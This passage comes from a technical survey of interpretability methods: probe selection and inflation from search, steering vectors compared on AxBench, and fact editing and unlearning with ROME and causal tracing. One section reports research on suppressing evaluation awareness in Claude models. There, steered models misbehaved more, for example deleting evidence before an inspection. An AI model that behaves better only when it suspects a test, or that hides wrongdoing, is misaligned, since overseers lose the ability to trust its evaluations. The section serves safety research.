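Selection inflation seems to have affected the AlphaEvolve run. Kramár and colleagues believe a large early drop in error came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happened to suit the measure being optimised. They reduced the noise by scoring each program on several seeds. By the run's own measure, the search closed about half of the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one. In the final comparison, the error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, which is 28% of the gap. The change of weights and training data may explain some of the difference, but Kramár and colleagues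 also say the gain was smaller than the search curve had led them to expect. The 2.53% comes from retrained probes and separate test prompts, so it should be mostly free of this inflation.

Choosing among seeds is a smaller search of the same kind. Picking the best of 100 seeds by validation error, instead of a typical one, lowered test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by a median of only 0.3. For one design, it raised test error slightly. The choice of architecture mattered far more, as the best designs beat the mean probe by almost 4 points. The paper notes that the best seed on the test set was often much better than the chosen one, and suggests that better validation data might narrow this gap. Some of the gap may remain, because the lowest of 100 test errors is partly luck.

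Repeated rounds make inflation harder to calculate, because a candidate that won by luck becomes the starting point for later ones. Hu and Tang measured this inflation in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores better. When every round reused the same 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out data. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

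### Other choices by rule and by sweep

Better hand designs soon followed the rolling-window probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a probe trained with its scores averaged over 16 tokens and with more weight on positions where its harm score is high. Each change helped, and the two together helped most. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) built on this in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They argued that probes which rely on a few high-scoring tokens raise false alarms when harmless conversations contain technical terms, so they averaged the eight highest-scoring windows instead of relying mainly on the top one. They also penalised uneven scores, but only on harmless conversations, because harmful content can appear in separate places.

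Their design scored 81.7% on chemistry questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 70.1% for the rolling-window attention probe, on a version of AUC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. The conversations in their specialist datasets averaged about 3,000 tokens, so dilution was a much smaller problem than in million-token prompts. On more general data, their probe did slightly worse than the best alternative. This is another case where hand design based on a diagnosis succeeded, and the diagnosis was again about the probe.

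He and colleagues had no comparable theory about which activations to read. Most probes use the residual stream, but in their tests the separate outputs of the attention heads or the multilayer perceptrons worked better. In chemistry, the perceptron outputs beat the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points. In biology, the best source depended on the model. They chose the source for each domain based on performance.

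A probe can avoid the choice of layer by reading every layer at once, as the Anthropic probe does. Its results got worse when the researchers gave it fewer layers. Kramár and colleagues did not test this option, which requires much more storage for activations. Sweeps are common for probes that read one layer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used layer 31 of 80 because an earlier cross-validation had favoured it. The final cross-validation put layer 30 ahead, but by so little that the difference hardly matters.

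*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one of two rules published in November 2026 for choosing a layer without labels. The rule scores each layer by the geometry of its activations, such as how many directions they spread over, and mildly favors layers about four fifths of the way up. In encoders, which read a whole text at once, the best layer beats the last one by 3.0 points on average, and the rule recovers 1.2 of those points. In decoder-only models, the type behind chatbots, it gained only 0.11 points, with another 1.49 available, and Batra and colleagues tested those models only on multiple-choice questions. The formula has no fitted coefficients, but they compared ten variants of it on the same encoder data that supply their main result, so search may have influenced its form.

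In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) choose where to probe based on what the model is about to say. They estimate how each activation would affect the model's output, then measure how much probability this gives to words related to the concept, which they call loudness. For predicting the next move of a language model navigating a grid, the loudest layer was the best one in a Qwen model. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the loudest layer was 15, which was less than 0.02 in accuracy below the best, layer 17. But accuracy in that model barely changed between layers 11 and 20, so Dimofte and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't clearly beat taking the middle layer. The rule was much more useful for choosing tokens. Probes did better on loud tokens than on random ones at every layer, by 0.12 to 0.16 in GPT-OSS and by up to 0.25 in Qwen.

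Simple rules for choosing tokens can fail without warning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reads the last token of the prompt, which works in five models. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe is close to chance at most layers, so the paper also reports an average over all tokens. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), scoring every token and keeping the maximum did worse than reading the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUC. The paper fitted its directions at the last token, and they did not carry over to other positions. A similar mismatch may explain why MultiMax did so badly on a probe trained with attention. Taking the maximum works well on long prompts only if the probe's scores are reliable at every token.

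Sweeps sometimes show that a choice hardly matters, or that the simplest option is fine. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares several tokens around the end of the user's turn and picks different ones for two models. The probes at these positions point in almost the same direction, and the paper calls the choice a small optimisation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries several layers, three types of probe and three ways of using the tokens, and chooses logistic regression on averaged activations.

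A sweep also needs labelled examples to spare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a situation that may arise when monitoring AI for misbehaviour, with thousands of normal (negative) examples and only a few bad (positive) ones. Holding out some of the positives for validation would leave too few for training, and scores based on so few would be very noisy, so they fixed all the settings in advance for their main results. With one to ten positives, training on all the available negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised AUC by about 0.05. However, they took the layer for Gemma-2-9B from Kantamneni and colleagues' sweep, which had far more labels.

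## Steering a model with features, averages and prompts

A probe can succeed by finding any direction that carries information about a concept. A steering vector has a harder job, because the model's later layers also have to respond to it in the intended way. In the standard method, an engineer picks a layer and adds the same vector to the activation at every token:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha w,$$

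where $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $w$ is a direction of length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The reading along $w$, which is the dot product $h_i \cdot w$, goes up by $\alpha$. Readings along any overlapping direction change too. If another concept's direction has a dot product of 0.3 with $w$, steering at strength 10 raises the reading for that concept by 3. This is one reason why strong steering has side effects.

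### Averages, features and trained vectors

Difference-in-means is the simplest way to choose $w$. The engineer records activations $H^+$ on texts that contain the concept and $H^-$ on texts that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

$$w_{\text{DiffMean}} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h.$$

The flattery vector that Panickssery and colleagues added to Llama 2 was of this kind. The method assumes only that the model represents the concept as a direction and that other differences between the texts average out. It needs no training, so the engineer has to search only for a layer and a strength.

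SAE steering replaces $w$ with the output direction of one feature, $w_{\text{dec},f}$, which is the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when feature $f$ is active. This relies on much more theory, since it assumes that the superposition hypothesis is correct and that the SAE has found the model's own concepts. Training the SAE also takes a great deal of optimisation, but only to reconstruct activations, not to change what the model writes. The engineer then has to find the right feature, usually from a description that another language model generated from texts that activate it.

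ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in *AxBench*, learns $w$ from examples by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains the network itself. Each token gets a detection score $a_i = \max(0, h_i \cdot w)$, and the average of the $k$ highest scores in the text sets the strength during training:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{Top}k} a_j\Big)\, w.$$

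Training then looks for the $w$ that minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{Top}k} |a_i|,$$

where $x$ is an instruction and $y$ is an example response containing the concept. The first term falls when the steered model is more likely to write that response. The second keeps detection scores low on all but a few tokens. The theory here is little more than the assumption that one direction is enough, and optimisation does the rest. When testing the vector, the engineer adds it at a chosen strength, as with the other methods.

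### The AxBench results

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini helped produce 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept. The researchers then tested 14 steering strengths on ten ordinary instructions, using five to choose a strength for each concept and method and the other five to score the result.

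A language model judged each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($r$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give some examples from their own run of the benchmark. With an alcohol feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. This scored 1.5, losing marks only for fluency. With a China feature turned up, it answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That scored zero, because it ignored the instruction.

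For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and the researchers put that prompt before the instruction. They also used AUC to measure how well most of the methods could detect a concept in new text.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light further training) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
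| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting clearly performed best. ReFT-r1 came close at layer 10 of the smaller model, scoring 0.633 to prompting's 0.698. In the larger model, prompting rose to about 1.07 while ReFT-r1 did not improve. The SAE features, which rely on the most theory, did worse than difference-in-means, a simple average of activations, though not on every concept. Difference-in-means won 58.7% of the direct comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

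Optimisation helped ReFT-r1 a great deal, but the supervised steering vector, which was also trained to make the example responses more likely, came last. This is possibly because its training always used a strength of 1, whereas the test multiplied the vector by a range of much larger or smaller factors.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad feature descriptions partly explain the SAEs' poor scores. All 500 concepts came from a published list of these descriptions, which looks generous to SAEs because each concept had its own feature, but the descriptions were generated automatically and were often shallow. When the team ignored the descriptions and picked whichever feature best separated the labelled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often had a better feature for the concept than the one with the matching description. Steering got slightly worse, so these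 results support the explanation only for detection.

Prompting does not win every comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, reports results from a benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues that tests methods for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a particular language. The score combines how often the model used the right language with how relevant its answers were, averaged over 32 languages. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 out of 100, an English prompt 67.7, a prompt in the target language 67.3, a linear probe 48.6, and a difference-in-means computed on SAE features 42.3. According to the survey, these figures compare whole pipelines, which may not have had equal tuning or compute. Still, the ranking suggests AxBench's large gap between prompting and averages does not extend to every kind of steering. Averages may work especially well for language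 because it affects nearly every token and is easy to vary while keeping the content the same.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

On AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts about as well as difference-in-means but steered less than half as well. One explanation is that a probe can use directions unrelated to the concept if they help cancel noise. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $(c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which gives $c$ exactly, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But the concept changes only the first number, and steering along $(1, -1)$ would also lower the second, which the model may use for something else. Difference-in-means gives $(1, 0)$, because the noise averages out. In this example, it detects the concept less accurately but steers better,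 because it leaves the second number unchanged.

Gurgurov and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also tried linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference in means to cancel correlated noise. The adjustment is meant to improve detection, but the method scored only 23.6 for steering, against 84.5 for the unadjusted difference. Jørgensen and Hansen draw the same distinction within an SAE. The encoder's weights are for detecting a feature, so they may include such corrections, while the decoder's direction is a better guide to what the feature represents.

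Noise cancellation can't explain every result, though. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering, even though the steering used decoder directions. Some directions may accurately represent a concept at a layer where changing them has little effect on the words the model produces.

### Selecting features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that features have two main roles. Input features respond to particular tokens in the text, and output features make the model more likely to write particular tokens. Steering requires an output feature, but an engineer who chooses a feature by looking at the texts that activate it will often get an input feature.

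To measure both roles, they first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature would most directly promote. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up strongly. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and compute

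$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)p \;-\; \text{the same quantity without steering}.$$

For a token near the top of the ranking, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so the score roughly equals the increase in the token's probability.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, which responds to the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up very high made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22, which promotes the word "hair", has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it led the model to describe a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Few features scored highly on both measures. High input scores were common in the first half of the network, and high output scores in roughly the last third.

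Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench test on the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filtered features scored below ReFT-r1's original benchmark result at layer 20 (0.630) but above it at layer 31 (0.401).

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement over the original SAE scores, which were 0.191 and 0.140. But about 29% of the total gain at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31 appeared before any filtering, perhaps because of a different sample of instructions or variation in the judge. The other methods might also have scored higher in a rerun. If a concept's feature failed the test, the researchers dropped the concept from the average instead of finding a better feature for it, while the scores for ReFT-r1 covered all 500 concepts.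 Dropping concepts doesn't help an engineer who needs to steer towards one of them.

The output score combines theory and search. The distinction between input and output features is a mechanistic hypothesis that determines what to measure. The measurement is a small trial of steering that needs only one run of the model and no labelled data. Removing the same number of features at random did not significantly improve results in the paper's main steering test, which supports the hypothesis.

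Many selection methods rank features by how strongly their activation correlates with a behaviour and keep the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that these were not the best features for steering. SAEs often split one concept across several features, and features pointing in a similar direction to a probe steered about as well as one another. The paper therefore suggests adding these neighbouring features to the selection.

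Jørgensen and Hansen relied much more on labelled data. They took tagged posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and measured how often each SAE feature was active in each post. They then matched features to tags by looking for features that were active often in posts with a tag and rarely in others. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. For each match they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions, using cross-validation so that they never scored a strength on the instructions used to choose it.

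On several forums, the resulting features came close to LoRA's AxBench score, but not to prompting's. Jørgensen and Hansen present the separate strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but AxBench had also used a strength chosen for each concept. They did tune more thoroughly, using more strengths and more instructions.

The theory about output features contributed little to this result, since performance fell only modestly when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score. Most of the benefit came from matching features to tags, which is a large search using labelled data. They were surprised that this worked, because a match shows only that a feature correlates with a topic. The AxBench researchers had also selected features with labelled data, but it had not helped.

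The two studies selected features differently, which may explain the different results. In AxBench, the concept was fixed and the researchers had to find a feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen chose feature and concept together, keeping only the pairs that matched best. Their tags were also simple topics such as baseball, and prompting did better on them too. They argue that easier labels can't be the whole explanation, because the features almost caught up with prompting on the concept part of the score. They also suggest that the 50-post minimum may have favoured popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to learn well.

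So SAE features can steer much better than they did in AxBench, at least for concepts that the SAE represents well. A useful filter came from theory in one study, but almost all the improvement in the other came from search. It is also unclear how much the learned dictionary contributes. Running the same selection on an SAE with random output directions, as Korznikov and colleagues did for probes, could help show this. The results may not carry over to other models, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

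### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

Prompting is a hard baseline to beat for making a model talk about baseball, but it is a poor substitute for steering when researchers want to keep a model from recognizing that it is being tested. Safety researchers want to know how a model behaves when it thinks its actions have real consequences, and it may behave better if it suspects a test. Telling it that the situation is real may not help, because it can doubt the claim or treat it as another sign of a test. Steering can weaken the model's internal representation of being tested without adding any text to the prompt.

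Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit unethical actions, whereas its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. But Sonnet 4.5 also said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, so the researchers wanted to know how much of the improvement depended on the model recognising the tests.

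The researchers used 14 steering vectors. Four were SAE features that had become more active on such tests over the course of training, including one for fake or suspicious content. Six more were features found by less systematic methods, such as checking which were active when the model mentioned being tested. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as a description of a fictional scenario and a description of a real one. The researchers subtracted each vector at every token, adjusting the strength by hand to get a large effect without making the model incoherent.

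Every vector made the model mention less often that it was being tested. Some also made it misbehave. The highest rates were 8% to 9% of the scenarios, but most vectors produced rates between 1% and 5% or had no effect on misbehaviour. In one scenario, the model worked for a company whose techniques it had been sharing with students, and it could delete the evidence before an inspection. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, but with one vector subtracted, it completed its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

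A strong disturbance might cause bad behaviour whatever its direction, so the researchers also subtracted ten random SAE features of the same size. Subtracting these caused a smaller drop in mentions of testing and no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the meaning of the SAE features mattered. The evidence is weaker for the vectors made from prompt pairs, because their sizes varied and did not match those of the random features. Anthropic also acknowledges that some vectors might contain information about ethical behaviour as well as testing, or that steering might have impaired the model's reasoning.

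The effect depended heavily on the scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to only a few percent, far below Sonnet 4's rate of over 40%. In a set about financial crime, it stayed at zero. These results suggest that awareness of testing explained some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour but not all of it. The 8% to 9% figure is the highest of 14 results, at steering strengths chosen to produce visible effects, so it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

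Theory and search both helped to find the vectors. The researchers hypothesised that training had strengthened a representation of being tested, and they found candidates by ranking features by how much they had changed. Vectors made from simple prompt pairs also worked. In a second experiment with longer, automated audits, one SAE feature and one prompt-pair vector each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. For the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used no SAE features, only three vectors made from contrasting prompts. Its controls were also better matched, because they came from similar pairs of sentences with no relevance to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing awareness of testing modestly increased misbehaviour, mostly helping users with harmful requests.

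In these experiments too, the four SAE features were more useful for steering than for detection. On an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, their activity only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports a similar gap in open-weight models. Its direction, computed from 16 pairs of prompts, can separate test prompts from ordinary conversations, but a prompt's reading along it had almost no correlation with whether the model mentioned being tested. Steering towards the test side still made three of the four models mention testing more, by up to about 0.7 points on a three-point scale. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also uses linear directions to steer open-weight models towards or away from awareness of testing, and tracks their performance on safety tasks.

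Changing the prompt can sometimes be a simpler fix. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions, which tell a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated awareness of testing even in capable models. This removes one trigger for suspicion, so it may not help when the task itself looks implausible, which the paper identifies as the main cause of this awareness.

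Steering may also do more to stop a model from mentioning a test than to stop it from recognising one. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to look for awareness that the model did not express. In a scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, steering almost eliminated mentions of testing and substantially reduced the signs of unexpressed awareness, but those signs remained fairly common. The oracle's descriptions could be wrong, and the researchers counted a response as aware if any of 50 sampled tokens suggested it, which makes high rates more likely. But if the measure is roughly right, the steered model still often recognised the test, and it might behave worse if it believed the situation was real.

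## Choosing where to edit a stored fact

Model editing changes a model's weights, so its effects last, whereas steering works only while someone is altering the activations. An engineer might use editing to correct an outdated fact or remove private information. Ordinary further training can do this too, but it often damages related knowledge, so it would help to know which weights store the fact. By 2022 researchers had a mechanistic hypothesis about where models store facts, and an editing method based on it worked very well. A year later, another team found that the method's success was almost unrelated to where each fact seemed to be stored.

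### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for stored facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that compares three runs of a model. In the first, the model receives the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model can no longer identify the landmark. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenter restores one activation to its value from the first run.

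If $P_*[o]$ is the probability of the right answer $o$ in the noisy run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}[o]$ is its probability once activation $h$ has its original value back, the indirect effect of $h$ is

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h}[o] - P_*[o].$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring one activation raised that probability to 30%, the activation's indirect effect would be 29.9 percentage points.

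Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of the attention heads recovered only 1.6. Activations just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, because the model must have computed the answer by then.

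These results led to the hypothesis that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. Attention heads in later layers would then copy this information to the position where the model writes its answer.

### Editing a fact with ROME

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP has two weight matrices. The first helps turn an activation into a vector $k$, and the second, $W$, turns $k$ into the MLP's output. ROME treats $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is a key that identifies the subject and $Wk$ is the information the model retrieves. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME changes $W$ so that the Space Needle's key retrieves new information.

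The engineer first records $k$ at the last token of "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the results to get the key $k_*$. The next step is to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". This takes gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is then

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

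where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Other keys change only as far as they resemble $k_*$. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$, the key $(0, 1)$ retrieves what it did before, while $(0.6, 0.8)$ gets 60% of the change.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". A good edit should work when someone rephrases the question, and it should not change the model's answers about similar subjects. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the model prefer the new answer for essentially all the edited statements and 96.4% of the paraphrases. For similar subjects, the model preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The harmonic mean of the three scores was 89.2, compared with 66.9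 for the best alternative, a constrained form of fine-tuning.

However, an earlier editing method based on interpretability performed poorly. It edits "knowledge neurons", which it finds by using gradients to measure each neuron's influence on a fact. The method scored 35.6, hardly better than the unedited model's 30.5.

Meng and colleagues also ran a sweep, applying ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, as expected from the average traces. The team took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

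### Tracing and editing individual facts

The average layer that tracing identifies can match the average best layer to edit even when tracing is useless for any particular fact. Suppose edits always work best at layer 6, while tracing locates individual facts anywhere from layer 1 to layer 11, with an average of 6. An engineer who edits each fact at its traced layer will usually do worse than one who always edits at layer 6.

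Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact and edited it with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, including the default, layer 6. ROME and a related method usually edit within layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Their main measure was the rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest increase possible:

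$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

For example, a rise from 2% to 51% scores 0.5. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse on facts that seemed to be stored there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

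Most of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from edits failing at the last tested layer, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other one. That left little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. But this can't explain the whole result, because Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and several goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. In these experiments, layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

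Tracing was most useful on a task the team designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. The results held on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with a different way of locating facts.

### Why ROME works anyway

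ROME can change a model's answer without finding where the original fact is stored. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Suppose five layers each add 2 points to the score of "Seattle" relative to "Paris", for a lead of 10. An edit at another layer that adds 15 points to "Paris" will change the answer, even though the five layers still add the same points as before.

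In a real network, later layers also depend on the output of earlier ones, so the effects do not simply add up. But ROME finds $v_*$ by running the rest of the model and adjusting the vector until the answer changes. This step is a small search, and it can probably compensate for a poor choice of layer based on the theory.

Hase and colleagues propose an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still find this puzzling, because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where new information enters. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured in the original paper that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, there was little reason to expect that tracing a fact would identify the best layer for editing it.

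According to Hase and colleagues, tracing shows where information about a fact is present during an ordinary run, while editing requires knowing where a change will have the desired effect. A successful edit therefore may not confirm that the fact was stored where the edit was made, which matters for claims to have explained a model.

Causal tracing did help narrow the options by drawing attention to MLPs and to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The layer is now often a default setting. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at a software toolkit's preset layer without running causal tracing.

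### Editing where the model looks facts up

Overriding a fact is enough for an update, but not for removing dangerous or private information. If the original fact is still in the model, someone may be able to recover it with a different question or a little retraining. The erasure experiments by Hase and colleagues were not designed to detect this, since they measured the model's answers to the original prompt and close variants of it.

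Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that methods like causal tracing tend to find the wrong stage of recall. In their account, a group of MLPs first looks up facts about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, and adds them to the residual stream. Later components extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. A method that measures only effects on the output will favour the extraction stage. Editing there can block one route to the answer while leaving the fact available through other routes.

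Their experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and chose the MLPs at the layers where accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such a probe, so they used patching for that dataset. They first identified the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

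Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected weights. They trained the model to give the new answers while preserving other facts and its ability to predict ordinary text. They compared the lookup stage with locations chosen by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. As further baselines, they trained random components, random MLPs, all the MLPs or the whole model. The localized and random selections had equal numbers of weights. They did not use the robustness tests to tune the training.

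All the methods did about equally well on prompts like those used in training, but they differed when the format changed. When the researchers assigned new sports to 16 or 64 athletes, only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, with an advantage of more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport.

The goal of another experiment was to make the models forget which sport all the basketball players play. The table shows how often the models still named the right sport, along with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Lower is better in the first two columns of results.

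| Weights trained | Ordinary prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Edits at the locations chosen by attribution patching looked perfect on the ordinary prompt, but the researchers could still recover more than three quarters of the facts by asking in another way. Training the whole model did nearly as well as training only the lookup stage, but it lowered the MMLU score by about two points. The lookup stage therefore had a large advantage over the traced locations and a much smaller one over training without localization.

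The relearning test showed a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits at traced locations, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup stage. However, editing the whole model, all the MLPs or even a random selection worked about as well as editing the lookup stage. The test is therefore stronger evidence against the traced locations than for the lookup stage. It was not very informative on CounterFact, because the models relearned at most 7% whichever method was used.

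Probes gave more direct evidence that edits at traced locations merely override a fact. In the early layers of models edited this way, a probe could still recover the original sport almost perfectly. After lookup edits, probes recovered the original sport less often and the new one more often than with any other localization.

This is a success for mechanistic theory. A hypothesis about the stages of recall led to a good place to edit and explained why the traced locations were bad. However, the experiments included no sweep over different blocks of MLP layers, so a search scored on robustness might have found the same layers or better ones.

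### Predicting what an update will do

The fact-by-fact results left open whether causal tracing is just a poor way to locate facts. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting synthetic facts at known locations in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in LoRA weights, a small set of weights added to the model. A localization score distinguished the two locations with an AUC of 0.981.

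They then tried to remove 36 of the facts by each route. The better route matched the storage location in only 17 cases, about the rate expected by chance, because changing the LoRA weights worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they were stored. With only two options and one nearly always better, no localization method could have helped much. But the experiment shows that even very accurate localization can be useless for choosing an intervention.

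Qian and colleagues' alternative is to predict the effect of the update itself. For each small group of weights, they use gradients to estimate what the first step of unlearning would do if only that group could change. They rank the groups by

$$s = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R,\, e_P,\, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}.$$

Here $e_F$ is the predicted forgetting, $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the predicted damage to ordinary retained knowledge and to specially protected behaviour, $e_N$ is the predicted change in neutral behaviour, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is derived from an analysis of how training changes a model and needs no trial runs, but the derivation uses no hypothesis about how the model stores facts.

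Their experiments also included a random set of weights of the same size as a control. Changing fewer weights tends to do less damage wherever they are, so without this control a localized edit can look better just because it is small. On a benchmark derived from TOFU, which tests the unlearning of fictitious information, the random set beat seven of the nine other existing or simple selection methods, including one based on storage. It finished less than 0.01 behind Qian and colleagues' full method, while the worst method finished 0.3 behind.

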